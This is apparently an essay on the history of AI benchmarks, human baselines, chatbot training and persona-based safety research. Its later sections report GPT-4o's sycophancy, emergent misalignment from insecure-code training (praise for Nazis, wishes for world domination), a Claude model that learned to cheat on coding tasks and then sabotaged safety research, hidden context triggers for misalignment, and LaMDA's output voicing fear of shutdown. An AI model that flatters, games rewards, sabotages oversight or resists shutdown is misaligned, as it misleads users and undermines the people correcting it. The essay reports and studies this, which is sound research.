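GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine existing tests of understanding written English, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. About a year later, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on it in *Human vs. Muppet* (named after two leading language models, BERT and BigBird). They hired crowdworkers, who do short tasks online for pay, and gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each test. Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The human score was 87.1, and the best model scored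 83.9.

The human score is based on the majority vote of five crowdworkers who were new to the task. Voting raises the score. If each of five people is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Lack of practice and vague instructions lower it. On the test of matching questions, models trained on 364,000 examples easily beat the crowdworkers. When Nangia and Bowman gave BERT only 1,000 examples, it fell below the human score. Linguistics students had also done better than the crowdworkers on a test of grammar, so Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative.

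The models were catching up so fast that researchers released a harder set, SuperGLUE, in 2019. *SuperGLUE* (2019) describes a stricter procedure for measuring human performance, in which only workers who did at least as well as the median during training could continue. But the human score for the whole benchmark combines new measurements with figures from earlier papers. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the conditions for human testing varied widely. Reported pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Models answered every question in a test, while people often answered a sample of 100, in one case 3% of the total.

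Some of the official answers were also doubtful. One question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is yes. A person who reads the passage carefully will be marked wrong, while a model trained on thousands of examples can learn the habits of whoever wrote the answers.

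In January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, just above the human baseline of 89.8. By 2023, the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's. Developers of the leading models now rarely report scores on either one.

### Translation, by the sentence and by the page

In March 2018, a Microsoft team announced human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) describes the test, which used about 2,000 sentences from a public translation contest. Bilingual crowdworkers saw each Chinese sentence with an English translation, either from Microsoft's system or from a professional translator, and rated the translation from 0 to 100. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of ratings, and it found no such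 difference.

Hayes and Ford had warned in 1995 against experiments that succeed by detecting nothing, because the judges may simply have asked the wrong questions. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that this had happened, and tested it in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* Microsoft had released its translations, so they could use the same ones. They asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles. For accuracy of meaning, the results were:

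| | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single sentences** | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| **Whole articles** | 37% | 11% | 52% |

The machine's lead on single sentences was small enough that it could have been due to chance, but the preference for the human version of whole articles was statistically significant. When the translators judged how natural the English sounded, they preferred the human version of both single sentences and whole articles, by a wider margin for whole articles.

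An article about a Chinese app shows why. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A judge who sees one of these sentences alone may find little wrong with it, but someone reading the whole article would think it was about three apps.

Toral and colleagues (2018) also found that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, people still did significantly better than the machine.

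Microsoft's claim was fair by its own definition, and the system was a real improvement on earlier ones. But the definition covered individual sentences, and people usually need whole documents translated. The contest's organisers responded in 2019 by having judges rate sentences in the context of the surrounding text. Translation systems have improved greatly since then. In the 2024 contest, general language models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in most language pairs, although the organisers' report was still subtitled "MT Is Not Solved Yet".

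### A finishing line

Researchers used human baselines to decide when a task was finished. Nangia and Bowman wanted one for GLUE so they could tell whether the benchmark had any "headroom" left. Measuring headroom this way treats the human score as the top of the scale, though a program can exceed it. Once programs scored close to humans on GLUE, researchers moved on to SuperGLUE, and then to harder exams.

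Human scores became a more standard part of benchmarks over these years. ImageNet's organisers added a human score after four years, GLUE gained one after a year, and SuperGLUE had human scores from the start. Of the three, only SuperGLUE fits the idea that designers set out to compare machines with people.

A human score can be a useful target even if it is set at the wrong level. Saon and colleagues said their lower figure for human error gave speech researchers "a significantly harder goal", and Microsoft reached it within months. The target does more harm when people assume that reaching it means the problem is solved. Declerck and colleagues describe researchers' disappointment when a supposedly superhuman system fails on realistic data.

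### Working alone

Comparing a person's score with a machine's requires a task that each can do alone and, for most benchmarks, an answer key. These requirements exclude a lot of what people do. Fletcher and Khan call the tasks that qualify "closed worlds", and contrast these with situations where goals conflict, information is missing and nobody has explained the rules. Separate scores also can't measure how well people and machines work together, and some researchers argue that this steers developers towards replacing workers.

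Recent work on ImageNet suggests that such comparisons can miss the benefit of combining people and models. When Volkov and colleagues went back to difficult images on which a language model had disagreed with their trained annotators, the annotators accepted the model's suggestion about half the time. In the other half, the annotators were right and the model was wrong. A contest between them on these images would have been roughly a draw, but Volkov and colleagues conclude that people using the model's suggestions produce better labels than either could alone, as Licklider would have expected in 1960.

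Still, a machine can do a task alone without being an agent. A program that labels a photograph, transcribes a call or translates an article is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and it needs no persona. The Atari games do require an agent, but DeepMind had been building agents since its early days and chose games that suited them.

SuperGLUE favoured specialised systems over chat assistants. Declerck and colleagues report that ChatGPT, without special training for the benchmark, scored 58 on its test of cause and effect, where people scored 100 and the best specialised system scored 99.4. If developers had cared only about beating people on SuperGLUE, they would have kept making specialised systems. The human baselines of these years are therefore poor evidence that comparing machines with people pushed the field towards agents or personas.

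### Are the benchmarks any good?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) makes a different complaint, that researchers treat a few tests as measures of general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything. He walks through several rooms of miscellaneous objects and finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues compare ImageNet and GLUE to this museum. They argue that no fixed collection of items can represent vision or language as a whole, and that these collections reflect what was available to the people who made them. They do not object to benchmarks for particular tasks.

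This argument is convincing against the claims people made for ImageNet and GLUE. A program can be better than Annotator 1 at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories without seeing as well as a person does. The argument is weaker against a model that does well on hundreds of unrelated tests, because an odd choice of items in one test matters less. But that defence depends on the tests being sound. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a disputed definition of what they measured, or no definition.

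*The Benchmark Trap* also blames the companies that gain from high scores. Its examples include FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for its creation and then advertised a model's score on it, and the funding stayed secret until the model was announced. The paper argues that well-known benchmarks mislead the public into thinking AI is becoming more "human-like". Benchmarks can mislead, but this argument conflates performing a task at a human level with being humanlike. GoogLeNet's error rate was close to Annotator 1's, which was evidence that the program was near human level at this task, but its different mistakes were evidence that it wasn't humanlike. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, while none of Annotator 1's did.

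In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 studies that included a human baseline. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of superhuman performance. They still consider human baselines vital for interpreting results, and they provide a checklist for designing and reporting better ones.

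I think that is the right response.

Human comparisons take little work. ImageNet's took one person about 25 hours, and researchers cited it for years. Such comparisons are also easy to understand. An error rate of 6.7% means little to most readers until they learn that a practised person gets 5.1%. Engineers can also use them to find problems that a better program should be able to solve. Comparing GoogLeNet's mistakes with Annotator 1's showed that these included small objects and photographs with colour filters.

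A human score can also show whether a test is fair. One of GLUE's nine tests used Levesque's Winograd schemas. As of May 2019, no model on GLUE's leaderboard had yet beaten a program that always gave the most common answer on this test, and several papers suggested that a flaw in the test explained their poor results. Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers scored 95.9% on it after 20 practice examples, so the low scores were due to the models.

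## Training models to converse: Meena, LaMDA and the assistant, 2020–2025

The human baselines of the 2010s came from tasks such as labelling photographs and transcribing calls, where a machine did not need to sound human. In January 2020, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google made humanlike conversation the goal in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, which presented Meena, a neural network trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. They described free conversation as a hallmark of human intelligence and probably "a requirement for true artificial intelligence".

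### Sensible and specific

Adiwardana and colleagues wanted to score humanlike conversation without rewarding deception, so they told their crowdworker judges at the start that they would be chatting with a chatbot. The judges decided whether each of its replies made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. When someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer is both sensible and specific. A reply that makes no sense is also counted as not specific. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

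In one example, somebody asks what your favourite island is, the other person says Fiji, and the first asks what's nice about it. The researchers stopped the conversation after each of these three lines and had several chatbots supply the next one. Meena did as follows:

| Meena had to follow | Its reply | Sensible | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question about islands | Hawaii, though it's "a tough one" | Yes | Yes |
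| The answer "Fiji" | It has been there once, and has never been anywhere more beautiful | Yes | Yes |
| The question about what's nice | "Just a beautiful place" | Yes | No |

All three replies are sensible and two are specific:

SSA = (100% + 67%) / 2 ≈ 83%

DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, managed one sensible reply out of three and no specific ones, for an SSA of 17%.

The second question is meant to catch chatbots that give safe, generic replies, as ELIZA's "Please go on" would have been. Adiwardana and colleagues built a chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% of DialoGPT's, but none were specific, so its SSA was 35%, below DialoGPT's 51%.

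In longer conversations on any subject, Meena scored 79%. People scored 86%, based on 100 conversations between company volunteers who knew they were talking to another person. A public version of Mitsuku, different from the one that had won the Loebner Prize, scored 56%.

SSA was meant to measure humanlikeness, and it seems to have done so. When the researchers asked crowdworkers whether replies were "humanlike", the chatbots' scores closely matched their SSA. The researchers compared chatbots using a fixed set of conversations called the Mini-Turing Benchmark. Some of its opening lines came from transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a contest first held nearly thirty years earlier.

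Meena has never been to Fiji, but its reply earned full marks because it is the kind of thing a person might say. The benchmark also included questions about tastes, such as whether the chatbot likes films, and the chatbot was expected to name a favourite without contradicting itself. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark left out simple sums and factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah runs. A chatbot could therefore raise its score by having a consistent persona with opinions and personal experiences, but not by being able to do arithmetic.

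### Better prediction, better conversation

The researchers didn't train Meena to get a high SSA. They trained it to predict the next piece of text, and measured its progress by perplexity. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that a model gave to the N pieces of text that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model gave the first piece a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Its perplexity would be the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, and the best version of Meena reached 10.2.

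Among versions of Meena with different sizes and settings, those with lower perplexity scored higher on SSA. A straight line accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93). This surprised the researchers, because other automatic measures had agreed poorly with human judges. But all the versions were trained on the same conversations, and nobody knew whether the trend would continue.

Meena became more humanlike just by getting better at prediction, which supports the explanation that humanlike behaviour comes from training on human text. But the goal of building a humanlike chatbot still mattered, because it led Google to choose social media conversations as the training text.

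### What LaMDA added

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's next conversational model, which was about fifty times the size of Meena. The researchers kept the two questions and added a third, whether a reply was interesting. If someone asks how to throw a ball, "pick it up and then throw it" is sensible and specific, but a more interesting answer explains how to hold the ball and swing your arm. Crowdworkers also checked whether replies broke a list of safety rules, and whether authoritative sources supported their factual claims, which the researchers called groundedness.

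Google used these ratings to train LaMDA as well as to test it. The model generated several candidate replies, discarded any that it predicted raters would find unsafe, and sent the one with the highest predicted quality ratings. It also learned to look up facts with a search tool. The finished model scored higher than crowdworkers on interestingness, though Thoppilan and colleagues point out that the workers had little incentive to be interesting. It remained well below them on safety and groundedness.

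Groundedness was a step from humanlikeness towards usefulness, but raters didn't check claims that LaMDA made as a character it was improvising, such as having baked three cakes last week.

Two further measures applied when LaMDA had a particular role. In one test it taught facts about Mount Everest while pretending to be the mountain, and in another it recommended music. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply was helpful and whether it suited the role, both for LaMDA and for the same model before any training on ratings:

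| | Helpful | Suited the role |
|---|---|---|
| **Everest, pre-training only** | 18% | 85% |
| **Everest, LaMDA** | 65% | 91% |
| **Music, pre-training only** | 31% | 84% |
| **Music, LaMDA** | 57% | 89% |

The model needed only one line of preparation to play Mount Everest, a greeting in which the mountain introduced itself. The pre-trained model stayed in character most of the time but wasn't very helpful. When a user asked how tall it was, it replied that the user was probably not worthy of such information. Later training improved helpfulness far more than role-playing, so at least in this test, being a convincing character and being useful were quite different skills.

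### Blake Lemoine

Thoppilan and colleagues warned in January 2022 that people might ascribe a personality to a system like LaMDA. That June, the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA for discriminatory language, believed it was sentient, meaning that it had experiences and feelings. He published an edited transcript in which LaMDA's output described emotions and a fear of being turned off. Google replied that the evidence didn't support his conclusion. The company put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

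The transcript is weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine raised the subject by telling LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asking if that was true. Agreeing and elaborating was a sensible, specific and interesting way to continue. The same model would describe itself as Mount Everest after a single line of greeting. This doesn't prove that LaMDA had no experiences.

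The episode is better evidence of how such a system can affect a person. Like Weizenbaum's secretary with ELIZA, Lemoine knew he was talking to a program. He also had professional experience with software, yet he came to see LaMDA as someone who needed his protection. This is only one case, so we can't judge from it how common the reaction was.

### An assistant for studying alignment

Researchers at Anthropic had by then proposed giving a model one fixed character. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021) described how to produce that character with a prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations between people and an AI assistant, totalling about 4,600 words, which two of the researchers had written without much planning. A base model given these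 examples of a polite and knowledgeable assistant will usually reply to the user in the same manner.

The full prompt, which a GitHub user called jareddk posted online, introduces the assistant as helpful, honest, "emotionally aware" and "humble-but-knowledgeable". In the sample conversations, it writes Python code, discusses an Emily Brontë poem and helps a user work out how to talk to a friend about her parenting. When a user asks about salting spaghetti, it checks whether they mean salting the water. When another asks about a Bangladeshi election in 1996, it admits ignorance in humanlike terms, saying its memory is "a bit hazy", and suggests Wikipedia. The prompt makes such admissions part of the assistant's character, whereas Thomas Whalen thought his program had lost the 1995 Loebner contest because it admitted ignorance.

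Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on OpenAI's GPT-2, had already tried something similar. The game let them write their own scenarios from December 2019, and one player later recalled that a popular choice was a conversation between a human and a friendly, very helpful AI. These players weren't studying alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people want and value. An assistant may just be an obvious thing to request from a model that can continue any text.

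Askell and colleagues defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless:

- **Helpful** means attempting the task efficiently, asking for missing details, and suggesting a better approach if the request is ill-informed.
- **Honest** includes expressing the right amount of doubt, so that the assistant is correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It also means being accurate about its own abilities.
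- **Harmless** means not being offensive, refusing to assist with dangerous acts, and taking care with advice that could have serious consequences.

The criteria can conflict, for example when someone asks for help building a bomb. The researchers also warned that imitating a humble, honest expert isn't enough, because the model may imply that it can book a flight when it can't. Meena's talk of a trip to Fiji would count as a failure by this standard.

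The researchers had several reasons for studying an assistant, but likeness to a person was not one of them. An assistant accepts any text, so testers can probe it however they like, and it can fail in countless ways. Working on one general system also makes it easier to compare techniques. The researchers thought the harms of existing models were worth reducing in any case. If they succeeded, they would have a baseline for studying more capable systems, and if they kept failing, they would learn which problems were hardest and have a stronger argument for caution.

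None of the fourteen conversations in the prompt shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour, which Askell and colleagues attributed to the "personality" that the prompt created. They then trained a model to respond without the prompt roughly as it had responded with it. People who compared the two preferred the prompted model by 53% to 47%, but the character no longer depended on a long text at the start of every conversation.

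Safety researchers designed the assistant character before anyone had a successful product based on it, and OpenAI soon adopted their three criteria. This complicates the claim that AI products came first and shaped the questions safety researchers asked.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, combined a chat format, training on human ratings and the character of an AI assistant. Earlier systems had some of these features without the others:

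| | Chat format | Training on human ratings | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meena, 2020** | Yes | No | Improvised |
| **Anthropic's prompted assistant, 2021** | Yes | No | AI assistant |
| **LaMDA, 2022** | Yes | Yes | Depended on the use |
| **InstructGPT, 2022** | Not usually | Yes | None in particular |
| **ChatGPT, 2022** | Yes | Yes | AI assistant |

InstructGPT shows what ratings could do almost on their own. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which often continued an instruction instead of carrying it out. About 40 contractors helped them to train it in three steps:

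1. The contractors wrote good responses to a range of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For other prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the model. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict which responses they would prefer.
3. The first model practised on more prompts, and the training adjusted it towards responses that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from what it had learned in the first step.

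This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors preferred the responses of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT even when it was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

Only 8.4% of the prompts were chat. Customers mainly wanted the model to write or rewrite text, suggest ideas and answer questions. Contractors recorded on the rating form whether a response would be "inappropriate for customer assistant" use, but the model had no name or life story.

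Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on large collections of public language tests. Contractors preferred InstructGPT nearly four times out of five. The public tests favoured tasks that a computer can mark, such as classifying text or answering a question, but these tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. In this case the developers trained on customers' requests instead of the usual benchmarks, as the explanation from commercial demand would predict.

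OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same method but different data. Its trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and an AI assistant, and it converted InstructGPT's examples into dialogues. OpenAI said the dialogue format lets the model answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge false premises. These are practical advantages because they help users correct the model's misunderstandings, as Weizenbaum had wanted in 1966.

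A chat format does, however, require someone for the user to talk to. OpenAI's trainers had to decide how an AI assistant would talk, and the model learned a character from their decisions. That character was so sketchy that a later essay called it a void. Giving the assistant a personal name was a separate choice, which Anthropic made with Claude, while "ChatGPT" sounds like software.

Training on ratings introduced its own distortions. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Anthropic had also begun training its assistant on ratings, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) raised the concern that such methods might align models only "on the surface".

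### Chatbot Arena

Once several companies had chatbots, people wanted to know which was best. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website, open since spring 2023, where anyone can help compare them. A visitor types whatever they like and receives responses from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one model, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and more than 3 million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

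To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model has a rating, ξ (xi), and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that a voter will prefer one model to the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance. Suppose instead that A wins 640 of its 1,000 votes against B, with no ties. The gap that fits this result is:

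ξ_A − ξ_B = ln(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 0.575

Only the gap between the ratings matters, so B could have a rating of 0 and A a rating of 0.575. On the Elo scale that chess players use, the same gap is about 100 points. With many models, the site finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, which lets it compare models that voters have rarely seen side by side. If B also beat a third model 64% of the time, the formula would predict that A beats that model 76% of the time.

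InstructGPT's reward model was trained with the same formula, but it scored each response instead of rating each model. Training a chatbot on people's preferences therefore prepares it for nearly the same kind of test, although the voters and prompts are different.

Chatbot Arena has no human baseline. People judge the models, which compete only with one another, so a response can win without resembling a person's. The site is therefore poor evidence that comparing machines with people drove the design of chatbots. But it did reward models for producing responses that people liked, and a system specialised for answering SuperGLUE's questions could not have produced such responses.

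A vote doesn't record why somebody liked a response. Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of experts, which suggests that correctness and usefulness strongly influenced their choices. But the conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, so most visitors voted after a single response, before they could try any advice. They might also have preferred a response because it was friendlier or agreed with them. The votes also can't show whether people want chatbots to sound human.

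The voters' standards have also risen, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The paper uses the site's votes, which suit this question because many of the models are fixed versions that a large and changing public has judged over many months. A rating can show that one chatbot was more popular than another, but unlike an error rate, it is not a fixed measure of quality.

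### Too much approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which millions of people were using in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company was trying to improve the model's default personality, but the result was "overly flattering or agreeable". Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval.

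According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. The company recognised that this could be dangerous for people with mental health problems or people emotionally dependent on the chatbot. It began withdrawing the update after three days.

OpenAI said that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company had given too much weight to users' clicks on a "thumbs up" button. Suppose someone describes a plan to leave their job and receives either a list of risks or warm encouragement. They rate the reply months before they find out whether the plan was any good. If they are more likely to click "thumbs up" on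 the encouragement, training on those clicks will make encouragement more common, whether the plan is good or bad.

This is one incident, and most of what outsiders know about its cause comes from OpenAI. Still, it shows that a measure can reward agreeableness even when it makes a model neither more useful nor more humanlike. A good friend or a competent adviser would have told some of these users that they were wrong. Meena's judges might also have marked down constant praise, because "What a great idea" fits almost any conversation and so isn't specific.

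Who gives the rating also matters. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged responses to other people's requests, so they had to guess what those people wanted, but they had less reason to enjoy flattery meant for a stranger. ChatGPT's users knew what they wanted, but they were rating responses about themselves and their own ideas. OpenAI said it would respond by giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice eventually disappoints people, but it won't help if they remain happy with a chatbot that always takes their side.

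## Personas as an object of safety research, 2022–2026

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about agents that pursue goals, and their arguments did not involve personality. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update because of ChatGPT's personality, and by then several research groups were looking inside language models for the patterns of activity behind flattery and malice. Safety researchers still asked what goals training might give a machine, but some now also asked what character the machine was playing.

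### Simulators and role-play

Interest in personas came from people who experimented with base models. In September 2022, nearly three months before the release of ChatGPT, a writer called janus posted the essay "Simulators" on the forum LessWrong. janus argued that a model such as GPT-3 is a simulator. It can write as a physicist, a liar or a robot, and these characters may have goals, but the model itself only continues the text.

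Earlier safety writers had mostly discussed systems that answer questions, carry out instructions or pursue goals. The blogger Scott Alexander had thought that training turned ChatGPT into such a system, but in *Janus' Simulators* (2023) he concluded that "GPT can only simulate". If developers punish it for playing bad characters, it plays good ones, until it plays only the helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On this view, when ChatGPT says it is a machine learning model, it is playing a part that happens to match the facts. It would also be playing a part if it threatened someone in the voice of Darth Vader.

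Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a similar argument in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions as one example. A person playing the game thinks of an object and answers accordingly, but a chat model need not have settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. It would therefore be a mistake to ask which object the model had in mind, though we can still say that it was playing someone who had one in mind.

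janus studied base models, which most users never see. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* argues that the work still applies to chatbots, because a chatbot gets most of its knowledge from the base model, and developers need a prompt to produce an assistant character before they have anything to reward or punish.

### The void

In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers had left the assistant character badly underspecified. When Askell and colleagues wrote their prompt in 2021, the training text contained no conversations with a helpful AI of this kind, so the model had to predict the words of a character that had never existed. It had a few adjectives to go on but little about what such a character would want or why it would help anyone, so it had to make up the rest. Once people started writing about ChatGPT, their descriptions entered the training text, and later models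 could learn from them what an AI assistant is like.

If this is right, stories about AI turning on people could help produce an assistant that does so. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that this effect was large. He reasoned that if a model had only two possible personas, one good and one bad, more discussion of dangerous AI might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, while post-training shifts them far more. Another reader replied that many characters would behave well throughout post-training, including one that was only pretending to be good. Post-training can't distinguish between characters that give the same answers, so the earlier training text might determine which one the model learns.

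Some experimental evidence supports the worry. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pre-training text and got a worse-behaved assistant after post-training. Adding descriptions of good behaviour had the opposite effect. This shows that post-training doesn't always erase the influence of such text, though the influence could shrink as developers do more post-training.

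### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues set out these ideas as a theory, the persona selection model, while claiming no originality for them. It has four steps:

1. **Learning characters.** In pre-training, the model learns to simulate many characters. In one story, a woman asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A base model continued it by having David write a lukewarm reference, which required keeping track of what he wanted and what she didn't know.
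2. **Casting the Assistant.** Developers lay out text as a dialogue between a user and an Assistant, and the model predicts the Assistant's lines.
3. **Refining the character.** In post-training, each reply that developers reinforce is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.
4. **Acting in character.** The Assistant's traits then influence what it does in situations that post-training didn't cover.

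The third step makes the theory testable. In its strictest form, training works like Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

P(character | request, reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | request, character)

Suppose a model starts by giving a 99% probability to a conscientious Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. Suppose also that a conscientious programmer would put an unrequested security hole in 1% of answers, and a malicious one in 50%. After training on one such answer, the odds become:

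malicious : conscientious = (0.01 × 0.5) : (0.99 × 0.01) = 0.005 : 0.0099

The probability of a malicious Assistant is now 34%, and a second answer raises it to 96%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, both characters would have supplied it, so the answer would not be evidence for either one and the probability would stay at 1%.

Marks and colleagues think this strict form is too strong, because post-training also teaches models some new things. But the looser theory still predicts that a narrow kind of bad behaviour can spread and that changing the request can stop it from spreading.

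### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

Jan Betley and colleagues had already found the first effect in 2025. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as how to make money quickly. Some of its answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a wish to take over the world. A model trained on secure code did not do this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

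The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each twice. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would hunt the person down with a gun. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*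 (2026) also found a decline in all four of the large models it tested, so the effect seems to occur mainly in large models.

Emergent misalignment also takes more bad examples than my calculation with Bayes' rule would suggest. DeepSeek-V3.1 had seen about 1,000 before its answers became significantly worse than those of the version trained on secure code. By then it had learned nearly all of the coding task, so Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided the problem by stopping training early. They therefore see emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of too much training. This is compatible with the persona theory, but a model that updated on each example like a careful reasoner should have changed its picture of the Assistant much sooner.

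### Changing what the request implies

The second prediction also held at first. When Betley's team again trained a model on insecure code, but had the users say they needed it for educational purposes, the broad misalignment did not appear in the team's tests. Researchers now use the term inoculation prompting for the general method of changing a training request so that an undesirable reply becomes acceptable. In one experiment by Tan and colleagues, the method reduced misalignment in a smaller OpenAI model from about 20% to 3%.

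Anthropic saw the same pattern when it trained a Claude model to cheat on coding tasks. The model went on to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but not when the training requests explicitly asked it to cheat. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. The result is hard to explain if the model only learns to imitate the replies it is trained on, because those were much the same in both cases.

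However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that some of these fixes had only hidden the problem. After training on the educational version of the insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to new questions that mentioned an educational purpose. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

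The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations in the training data. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when they told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python text. An inoculation prompt could also trigger misaligned answers, as could a similar prompt with the opposite meaning.

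These findings complicate the persona theory but don't refute it. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. A developer who tests the Assistant in ordinary conversation and finds a pleasant character may therefore miss a different persona that appears when the model writes code.

### Finding characters inside a model

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model has drawn on characters it learned before post-training. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for these characters in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into many separate patterns, called features, that researchers can often interpret.

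Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one. They named the feature with the most control over misalignment "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

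Several of the other important features related to sarcasm. One was especially active in models trained on absurdly bad advice, such as never to see a doctor, and less active in models trained on subtly wrong advice. This fits the persona theory, since a person who says something absurd is likely to be joking. It also took only about 120 examples of secure code to make the model trained on insecure code behave well again on the researchers' main test.

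*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one of them could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that might explain these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

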